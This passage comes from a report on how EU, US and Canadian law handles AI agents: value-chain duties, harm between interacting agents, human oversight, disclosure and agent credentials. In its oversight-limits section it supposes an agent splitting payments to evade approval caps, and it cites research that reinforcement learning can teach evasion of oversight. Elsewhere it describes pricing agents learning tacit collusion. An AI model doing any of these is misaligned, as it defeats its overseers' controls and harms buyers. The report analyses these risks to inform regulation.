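However, the original provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This large exception is fair to an integrator whose customer ignored the terms, but it could leave a small firm responsible for a conformity assessment on software it did not write, with no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs. It also gives integrators another reason to exclude recruitment in their terms.

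Becoming the provider of the underlying model is much harder. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this is the case when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. An integrator that used 10^21 operations to tune a systemic-risk model on office correspondence would reach about 0.03% of that threshold. The laboratory will therefore nearly always remain responsible for the model, even though a firm can become responsible for a system almost by accident.

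Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### What suppliers have to pass on

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a GPAI model. The AI Office may recommend voluntary template terms for these agreements.

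This works for an integrator that buys one model directly from one laboratory. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) considers an agentic system that analyses job applications using several models and outside web services. The system's provider may be unable to identify all its suppliers, let alone sign a contract with each. A web service becomes part of the system only when the agent calls it, so the service's operator may never learn that it is involved. It is also unclear whether the open-source exemption helps, because services that are free to use are rarely open source.

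Schnurr therefore proposes that information should be requested through existing contracts. The integrator would ask its direct suppliers, and they would ask theirs. A supplier would have to help only if it had a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and it could exclude high-risk uses in its terms unless its marketing or conduct showed that it had accepted them. Each request would have to relate to a specific legal obligation, and the integrator could ask more about components that had more influence on the system's risks. For secrets such as security vulnerabilities, a trusted third party could check the material and report to the integrator.

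This is probably the only arrangement that companies could operate at scale. However, the search service in the office agent would have no duties, even if a change in its results altered how the agent ranked people. Schnurr also acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely covers exchanges further up the chain, so the integrator would depend on contracts between other companies. The proposal would suit large suppliers, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported the project behind the paper. CERRE, the think tank that published it, states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

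### The many-hands problem

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt see these gaps as a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does but none has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. They accept that the AI Act recognises this division of labour but argue that it relies too heavily on disclosure. This approach depends on companies further down the chain being able to manage risks using what the companies above them report, and it fails when that information arrives late or lacks detail. Even with excellent documentation, an integrator cannot interrupt an agent without technical means of monitoring and overriding its actions.

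They regard toolmakers as perhaps the hardest case. A payment service or browser extension can determine how much damage an agent can do, yet its maker is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, so contracts are almost the only way to obtain the maker's cooperation.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why knowledge about risks fails to reach the user. Companies may keep it confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when somebody combines their products. Better contracts can help with confidentiality but do much less about risks nobody has noticed yet.

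The AI Act puts the integrator in a similar position to a car manufacturer, which buys brakes, sensors and software from dozens of companies and still answers for the finished car. But a laboratory can update a model it hosts for thousands of customers overnight, while a brake supplier cannot replace the brakes that quickly in cars already on the road. Unlike a car, an agent also picks new components while it is running, when it calls a web service. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already supply under the Act. This would help regulators see patterns across companies, but integrators would still need advance notice of model updates.

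### Whether model providers should carry more

*Ahead of the Curve* (2025), a report by the non-profit The Future Society on agents under the AI Act, assigns measures to all three roles but places particular responsibility on model providers. Presenting a draft, Staes-Polet said this was because of the providers' resources and technical expertise. A provider can afford specialist evaluators and can examine the model itself, which an integrator with a dozen programmers usually cannot. Staes-Polet also argued that providers must consider agents that outsiders build on their models, such as AutoGPT, as well as their own.

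Another argument for placing some duties on model developers is efficiency. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some safeguards, such as those that stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model itself. Otherwise every agent builder would have to add its own version. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite American experience with software companies that shifted risk management onto their customers, who had little practical control over the product.

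The main objection is that a model provider cannot foresee every use, and some risks arise only from one customer's combination of tools and data. Gardhouse and colleagues make this point themselves and conclude that risk management for agents must continue during deployment. If the law held providers responsible for every use, they might forbid many useful ones or demand to inspect their customers' business.

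However, a laboratory can foresee that customers will give its model payment tools without knowing about the Belgian firm. It can test how the model behaves when given a payment card and conflicting instructions, publish the results, and give notice before it changes the model. The integrator can then test the particular set of tools it sells. Dividing the duties this way seems more workable than asking which company is responsible for the whole agent.

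*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* offers a similar test, under which responsibility should depend on each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The business using the AI would remain primarily responsible. In the case of the notes about career gaps that changed how the agent ranked applicants, the laboratory supplied a model that generalises from such notes. The integrator had the agent keep them and could have limited what it stored, while the firm's managers made the decisions the agent learned from. The integrator had the most control and probably the best chance of preventing the problem, but the firm should still have noticed that applicants with career gaps had stopped appearing near the top of the rankings.

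Contracts should not be able to undo this division of duties entirely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a customer as the owner of a deployed system does not make the customer responsible for layers it cannot control. The Code of Practice is fairly detailed about responsibility within the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four functions that the provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These do not settle what the integrator should do, because they are all internal to the provider.

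### Harm that arises between agents

Dividing duties is even harder when agents from different companies interact and each works as designed. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when one large sell order set off reactions among automated trading systems. Nearly $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned.

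Nugteren also cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The experiment concerned adversaries who combine models on purpose, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary agents cause harm when they interact. But it shows that testing each model separately can miss what the two can do together.

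This can happen in ordinary business when two pricing agents push each other's prices up. Suppose two toner suppliers let agents set their prices. Supplier A's agent is instructed to charge 1% less than supplier B. Supplier B delivers faster, so its agent charges 5% more than supplier A. Supplier B starts at €80 a cartridge. Supplier A's agent sets €79.20, supplier B's agent responds with €83.16, and after the next round their prices are €82.33 and €86.44. Each round multiplies supplier B's price by 0.99 × 1.05, or 1.0395. Its cartridge costs about €118 after 10 rounds and about €161, twice the starting price, after 18. If the agents adjust prices once a day, this takes less than three weeks.

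Both instructions are reasonable, and a check that flagged daily increases above 5% would never trigger. Prices rise because the product of the two factors is more than 1. If supplier B's agent added only 1%, the product would be 0.9999 and prices would slowly fall. Each supplier knows only its own factor, so neither can calculate the product before the agents start.

Agents that learn from results could also keep prices high without following such a rule. Suppose a cartridge costs each of two suppliers €60, and buyers want 100 a day and always choose the cheaper seller. If both charge €80, each sells 50 and earns €1,000 a day. A supplier that cuts its price to €75 sells all 100 and earns €1,500 that day, but if its rival matches the cut the next day, each then earns €750 a day. After three days the price-cutter has earned €3,000, the same as if it had stayed at €80, and from the fourth day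 it is worse off. An agent that maximises monthly profit could therefore learn to leave the price at €80 without communicating with its rival.

Nugteren suggests that competition law may be better suited than the AI Act to dealing with this kind of collusion. But European and American cartel rules generally require some agreement or coordination between companies, and two agents that separately learn not to undercut each other may not meet that test.

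### What the AI Act and the Code require on interaction

The AI Act addresses interaction between AI systems mainly for high-risk systems. Article 9 sets a general duty to manage risks, and Article 72(2) requires monitoring after sale to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Code of Practice goes further for models with systemic risk. It lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers should consider, and its possible safeguards include techniques for safe ecosystems of agents.

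None of this would have stopped the toner prices from doubling. Setting toner prices is not a high-risk use, so Articles 9 and 72 do not apply to either agent. The Code binds only model providers that have signed it, and two small suppliers' prices are not a systemic risk. The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, but Nugteren points out that this does not cover independent agents whose separate purposes are all low-risk.

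Even where the rules apply, they leave many questions unanswered. A test of one model's tendency to collude cannot detect behaviour that appears only when it meets another company's agent, and no provider can test every possible partner. Nugteren recommends testing types of situation instead, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and dealings with systems that have different objectives. Model providers would document what they know about interactions and state what they have not tested, while system providers and deployers would test the actual setting. For the toner agents, a short simulation against a rival that always charges 5% more would have revealed the problem.

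It is also unclear who must act on the results. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) notes that the Code acknowledges risks from interacting agents but gives no guidance on how to mitigate them at that level, or on whether model providers have any responsibility for doing so. The Act gives companies no mechanism for sharing what they find, so each sees only its own part of the exchange. Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is difficult even with full records. In a 2025 study that Nugteren cites, the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%.

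### The agent builder in American law

American law is often described as regulating the laboratory through frontier statutes and the business that uses the agent through sector and consumer rules, while placing no specific duty on the company that builds the agent. The frontier statutes largely fit this description. California's SB-53, for example, applies only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, which an integrator has not done. Gardhouse and colleagues note that SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid some of the AI Act's classification problems by focusing on the developer, but may miss highly capable agents built by smaller companies.

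The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system of any size in the state, including integrators. But its main prohibitions for private companies cover intentional conduct, such as developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. An integrator that carelessly sold an agent with a biased ranking would probably not breach them. Colorado's repealed 2024 act placed broader duties on developers of high-risk systems. Its replacement appears to keep a lighter version of these duties, mainly providing documentation to businesses that use the technology.

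General law also applies to agent builders, and courts are still working out how. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of whether existing laws, written for people, can deal with breaches by models and agents after they happen. OpenAI itself operates the models and agents in the case, so the outcome may settle little about agent builders that are separate from the model developer.

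The Texas act has no counterpart to Article 25(4). An integrator in Dallas that wants information about a model's failure modes, or a month's notice before the laboratory replaces the model, has to negotiate for it in its contract. A small company buying standard access will usually have to accept the laboratory's terms.

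## Human oversight of systems built to act alone

No matter how the law divides duties among companies, it also relies on a person who can notice an agent's mistake and act on it. This is awkward because businesses buy agents so that nobody has to follow every step.

The person overseeing an agent can step in before, during or after its actions. An office manager might approve each card payment before the agent makes it, watch the agent at work and stop it when something looks wrong, or review its actions at the end of the week and correct what she can. Prior approval can prevent harm but slows the work. Watching causes less delay but fails when the damage happens faster than anyone can react. Later review can reveal patterns that no single action shows, such as the gradual marking down of applicants with career gaps, but it comes too late for the applicants already turned away.

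*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses a scale of five levels of autonomy. At the fourth level, the agent works alone but pauses for approval before consequential actions, and at the fifth, it runs without pauses while a person monitors it and can intervene. Much of the legal debate is about which of these two arrangements the law requires.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

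Article 14 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems. They must design a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies,
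- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse it, and
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to monitor a system and stop it. The power to reverse an output also supports later review. The article expressly requires prior approval in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control.

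Some of the wording does not fit agents well. A recruiter can disregard a system's recommendation, but disregarding an email that an agent has already sent does not undo it. A safe state is also hard to define for a system that works through other people's software. If the manager stops the agent after it has placed a new toner order but before it has cancelled the old one, the firm has two orders.

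The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources, including how many people share the oversight.

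Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which can make prior approval compulsory. Article 14 lets a provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. If the integrator's instructions require a manager to approve every rejection of an applicant, the Belgian firm must comply.

These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, will apply to recruitment agents from December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They will cover the office agent only because it shortlists applicants. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bad toner contract poses no such risk.

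Technical standards should eventually fill in the detail. Nannini and colleagues expect the European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, to address the gap that arises when a system carries out many steps alone, but the standard was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

Authorities will also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an agent has a stop button and that somebody has attended a training course, but finding out whether that person would press the button requires an experiment, such as one in which the tester adds deliberate errors to a day's work.

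### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already binds the Belgian firm. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the recitals is online recruitment without human intervention. The rule doesn't cover ordering toner from a company, because that isn't a decision about an individual.

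The right has exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

A decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely signs it off at the end. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" in the FRONTIER Act poses a similar problem of definition. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same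 reasoning, if a manager reads only the ten applications that the agent ranked highest, the ranking is arguably the decision to reject the other fifty.

The contract exception probably does not help the firm, because a manager can read sixty applications. Under the guidelines, the exception may cover an employer that needs software to produce a shortlist from tens of thousands.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision. The proposal belongs to a separate package on data law, also called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

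The member states seem to have dropped the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to remove them. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, lists the GDPR changes then planned, none of which concerns automated decisions. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations on the final law must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position. This should happen in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, although Parliament could revive the amendment.

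### Rules for government agencies in Canada and the United States

Canada and the United States also have federal oversight rules, but these bind only government bodies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions. A department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Decisions typically have brief and reversible effects at level I and irreversible and perpetual ones at level IV. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

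In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such uses, including testing before deployment, training for staff and a way for people to appeal. Human oversight must be "suitable" for the use, and where practicable the system must have a fail-safe that limits harm. Agencies decide what is suitable, and their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements.

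| Rule | Who must comply | Approval beforehand | Watching and stopping | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Required | Overseers must be able to reverse outputs |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations taking significant decisions about individuals | A person must take a real part, unless an exception applies | No specific rule | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
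| Canadian directive | Federal departments | A person decides at levels III and IV | Departments monitor outcomes | People can challenge decisions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | No general rule | Suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | People can appeal |

The Canadian directive specifies most clearly when a person must make the decision. However, it does not cover private firms, so it would not protect an applicant to one in Toronto.

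### The argument that people cannot oversee agents

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to act largely on their own. Oversight works only if someone can follow what the agent does, has enough time to intervene, and does so when it matters. If any of these conditions fails, the oversight duty does little more than assign blame to a person.

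Monitoring an agent is harder than checking a single output, because a harmless-looking step may depend on a note the agent stored weeks earlier. Developers often respond by showing the user a plan before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 participants, who used an agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk. The method worked well when the plan was good and participants stepped in where necessary, but they also trusted plans that only looked plausible. Participants handled one short task at a time, which is easier than supervising an agent all day alongside other work.

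How long a person has to intervene depends heavily on the action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's usage data, found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among actions taken by customers' own agents, however, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions a day would take about three that nobody could undo. The office agent's share is probably higher, because nearly half the activity in the sample was software engineering, where tools usually keep earlier versions. The 0.8% figure also relies on classifications by Anthropic's own model. Even so, a person who notices a mistake an hour later can still correct it for most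 actions.

The evidence on whether people intervene when they should is worse. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This does not show how many requests they read, and most may have deserved approval. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to study the next one closely. McCain and colleagues found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval with watching, which may be sensible for coding.

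A recruitment experiment tested more directly how well reviewers catch errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too in up to 90% of cases, although they had the final say over every choice. They were online volunteers with no real vacancy to fill, and a manager who has to work with the new colleague might take more care.

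Training may not stop people from following flawed AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Doctors who received flawed advice from a language model in three of six cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose advice was free of errors. Part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice, since no group worked without the model. Yet the doctors had the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, and they still followed bad advice often enough to lower their scores.

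The argument is therefore strong against requiring people to approve every action, but weaker against oversight in general. People often have time to correct an agent, but they are much less dependable when they have to approve everything it does.

### What it would take to check the office agent

Suppose the office agent takes 400 actions a day, counting every email, search, file and payment, and the manager needs 30 seconds to check each one. Approving every action would take her three hours and 20 minutes, over 40% of an eight-hour day, and the agent would sit idle whenever she was in a meeting. With so much time lost, the firm would sensibly switch the approvals off or stop buying the agent.

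Suppose that the 400 actions include eight payments and twelve rejections of applicants, and that the manager approves only these. At 30 seconds each, she needs ten minutes, but half a minute is far too short to review a job application. Spending three minutes on each rejection would give the applicants six times as much attention and raise the total to 40 minutes, which is still a fifth of the time she would need to approve all 400 actions.

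This leaves 380 actions that nobody approves. The manager could review a random sample of 20 at the end of each day, which would take another ten minutes. If four of the 380 are wrong, her sample has about a one in five chance of including at least one of them. Over five working days, the chance rises to about two in three, if she recognises a mistake when she sees it. Daily sampling would probably uncover a persistent fault within a couple of weeks, but it would do almost nothing to protect against a single disastrous email.

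### Oversight through limits and irreversible steps

Supporters of oversight can answer that a person does not have to check each action. The firm can decide in advance what the agent may do, how much it may spend and which steps need a person's approval, and reserve human review for decisions that are hard to undo.

Safin and Balta separate actions that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, from those that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. A manager's approval does not make an action such as a payment any easier to reverse. The wider an agent's powers, the less autonomy it should have, so an agent that can only read may reasonably run almost unattended. The office agent can make payments, enter into contracts and write to strangers, so on this view it needs points at which it must stop.

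They distinguish two ways to make an agent stop. A checkpoint is a pause that occurs every time, whatever the agent's output. With escalation, the agent asks for help when it is unsure or the case falls outside its remit. Escalation saves more time and seems to work to some extent, since McCain and colleagues found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. But it depends on the agent recognising its own mistakes. The vending agent that sold metal cubes below cost had no reason to ask for help, because it saw nothing wrong. Payments and rejections therefore call for checkpoints.

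Limits need careful drafting as well. Suppose the firm requires approval for any payment over €200, and the agent accepts a twelve-month toner contract at €90 a month. The first instalment needs no approval, although the firm has committed to spending €1,080. The limit should apply to the whole commitment. The firm also needs a cap on total daily spending, or the agent could make eight payments of €190, totalling €1,520, without requesting approval. An agent might learn to split orders in this way if its training rewarded finished tasks and approvals slowed it down. Nannini and colleagues list compliance problems specific to agents, including the risk that reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches them to evade oversight.

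The AI Act allows this approach. Under Article 14, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and the provider may build them into the system. Spending caps, blocked tools and compulsory pauses qualify. But a firm could not set a cap and then ignore the agent, because Article 14 also requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone to do so. The American memorandum is looser still, and a hard limit on what an agent can do is a natural example of the fail-safe it calls for. Canada's directive comes closest to adopting this approach, since it bases the requirement for human decisions on impact levels that depend partly on whether the effects can be reversed.

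Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter. Unless an exception applies, it requires a person to take a real part in each rejection, and no cap or permission setting can substitute for that. Three minutes per application might be enough if the manager reads it and is free to disagree with the agent. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that she should read the application before she sees the agent's ranking, which would use up some of the time the firm bought the agent to save.

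## Disclosure, agent identity and records of what an agent did

A manager can correct an agent only if she can find out what it did, and an applicant can contest an automated rejection only if she knows that software was involved. Transparency rules should provide this information, but they tend to merge three tasks. A person who receives a message may need to know that an AI system wrote it. The operator of a website or of another company's agent needs to know whom an agent acts for and what it is allowed to do. An investigator needs a record from which to reconstruct events. Labeling an email as AI-written is of little use to the investigator, and the recipient learns nothing from a log on the firm's server, however complete it is.

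### What Article 50 requires of agents

Article 50 of the AI Act places two duties on providers of systems such as the office agent. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)). They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect (Article 50(2)). Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to introduce the marking. The article's other duties fall on deployers and concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some published text.

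Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), Article 50(1) covers an agent if it can interact with the people instructing it or with others while doing its task, for instance when it manages correspondence or negotiates a contract. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot predict whether an agent will interact with people, and in that case they should build it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including a person who represents a company. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

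The guidelines' duty to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The addition is sensible because anyone who receives an order needs to know who will pay for it. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislature never passed. In July the Commission had approved only the content of the guidelines, which would apply once it had formally adopted them in all languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted, but gives no date for the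 formal adoption.

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so an integrator with a turnover of €4 million would face a fine of at most €120,000.

### An email to an applicant

Suppose the office agent emails a rejection to the applicant it ranked eleventh. The email needs a notice because the agent is interacting with a person. The European Commission gives an AI label at the top of an agent's email as one example. A line stating that an AI agent sent the message for the firm would be enough. The Commission considers generic references to an assistant ambiguous, so signing the email "Office Assistant" would not meet the requirement. A notice found only in the terms and conditions is also insufficient. The integrator must probably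 also give the text a machine-readable mark. If the integrator lets customers switch the label off, it risks a fine rather than the customer, because Article 50(1) does not bind deployers.

No notice is necessary when a person has properly reviewed the text and sends it as the applicant's main correspondent. The possibility of review is not enough. A manager who reads the application, edits the draft and sends it under her own name does not need to label the email. If she clicks through twelve drafts in a minute, she probably does, even though the emails may look identical to recipients.

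The label also doesn't disclose that the agent ranked the applicant, which is what matters most to her. From December 2027, Article 26(11) will require the firm, as deployer, to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The firm could put both notices in one message. Before that date, the AI Act entitles her to know that software wrote the rejection, but not that software shortlisted her competitors. The GDPR separately requires notice of solely automated decisions.

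### Disclosure laws in the American states

Most American disclosure laws apply only when a consumer might mistake a company's software for a person. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states that had passed laws on consumer-facing AI by June 2026, but their list leaves out Maine and Utah, which also have disclosure rules. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes how the states differ on when and how often a business must disclose. California has since added a law on customer service chatbots, *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (California Legislature, 2026), which the governor signed on 28 September. The version that passed the Assembly also required large businesses to connect customers with a human within five minutes of a request during business hours, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative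 Tracker* (2026).

| Measure | What it covers | When the business must disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Chatbots in consumer transactions | If a reasonable consumer could think a person is there; no set moment | In force since September 2025 |
| Utah SB 226 | Generative AI dealing with consumers | On a clear request; without one in higher-risk dealings with regulated occupations | In force since May 2025 |
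| Connecticut SB 5 | Companion chatbots | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | In force since October 2026 |
| California AB 1609 | Customer service chatbots of large businesses | In the Assembly's version, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | Signed September 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3021 | Chatbots, AI agents and avatars in consumer transactions | If a reasonable consumer might be misled | Not enacted |

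The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3021* (2025) is unusual because it named the "artificial intelligence agent" alongside the chatbot. Its sponsor soon proposed removing the term in *Amendment to House Bill 3021* (2025), which would have covered only chatbots and waived the notice where the use of a chatbot was obvious. The House adopted neither version. Steptoe lists the bill as failed, but LegiScan's *IL HB3021* shows it returned to the House Rules Committee on 17 April 2026 and remains pending there.

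Naming agents would have made less difference than it seems, because the Illinois bill covered only software in conversation with a consumer. It would have missed an agent that rejects a job applicant or negotiates with a supplier's sales staff. Article 50 covers both cases because it protects any natural person. An older California law is closer to the European rule. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), it bans using a bot to mislead another person about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or purchase. This could apply to a purchasing agent presented as human, even if the seller is not a consumer.

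### When the other side is software

Article 50 hardly applies to the toner negotiation. The European Commission excludes exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a person, and it exempts from the marking rule agent-to-agent messages that only machines process. This changes if one of the supplier's sales staff takes over the thread. The office agent may not be able to detect this, so the integrator's safest design is to have the agent identify itself in every opening message.

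The exclusion makes sense for a rule meant to protect people from deception, but the supplier still needs to know whether the agent is authorized to commit the firm to buying twelve months of toner. A message claiming that authority doesn't prove it, because any impostor could write the same message.

Few agents can prove even which product they are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Only seven publish stable identifiers that websites can check, and six look like an ordinary Chrome browser to the sites they visit. One product, ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signs every request, and websites can verify the signature against a public key. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which customer sent it or what that customer authorised.

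### How delegated credentials would work

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose adapting existing security standards to this problem. The paper consists mostly of questions and candidate standards. For a toner order from an online shop, the standards could fit together as follows.

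1. The firm registers the agent under its own identifier, separate from any employee's, and records which manager is responsible for it. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, can create this identity and later remove it.
2. When the agent starts, it obtains a short-lived cryptographic credential through SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software. It can now prove which agent it is.
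3. The manager logs in and delegates a limited power, such as buying supplies at this shop for up to €200 in total until six o'clock.
4. An authorisation server issues a token under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access. The token is a signed file that names the agent, the manager, the shop and the limits.
5. The agent sends the token with its order. The shop checks the signature and the limits, and refuses an order for €250.
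6. The token expires at six o'clock. If something goes wrong earlier, the firm can revoke the agent's access.

Many users give an agent their own password instead. The shop's records then show that the manager bought the toner, and nobody can separate her actions from the agent's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments on the concept paper, warns that this destroys accountability. Long-lived access keys carry a related risk because anyone who gets hold of them can use them. A token tied to the agent's own cryptographic key is much less useful to a thief.

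The scheme works best inside one organisation, or between companies that already have a relationship. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources, like the supplier's, out of the project's first phase. The supplier's agent would have to trust the Belgian firm's authorisation server, possibly without any information about it. The European Commission suggests in a footnote that EU Digital Identity Wallets and the proposed European Business Wallets could hold verifiable statements of an agent's identity and powers. This is promising for trade within the EU, but the guidelines mention it only as an example.

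NIST's work is voluntary and at an early stage. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST is still taking comments. Even a mature scheme would establish only that an agent had permission to act, and an authorized agent can still make mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product.

### Privacy and access for small developers

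Putting the Belgian firm's name on a toner order reveals very little. But if an individual's agent were comparing debt advisers or fertility clinics, naming its user to everyone it contacted would reveal more about that person than ordinary browsing does. The European Commission's guidelines call for the agent to disclose its principal in both cases. A better rule would require the name only when the agent makes a commitment, such as a booking or a purchase. Before that, the agent could use a different identifier on each site, and the company that issued the identifiers could connect them to a person if a court ordered it to.

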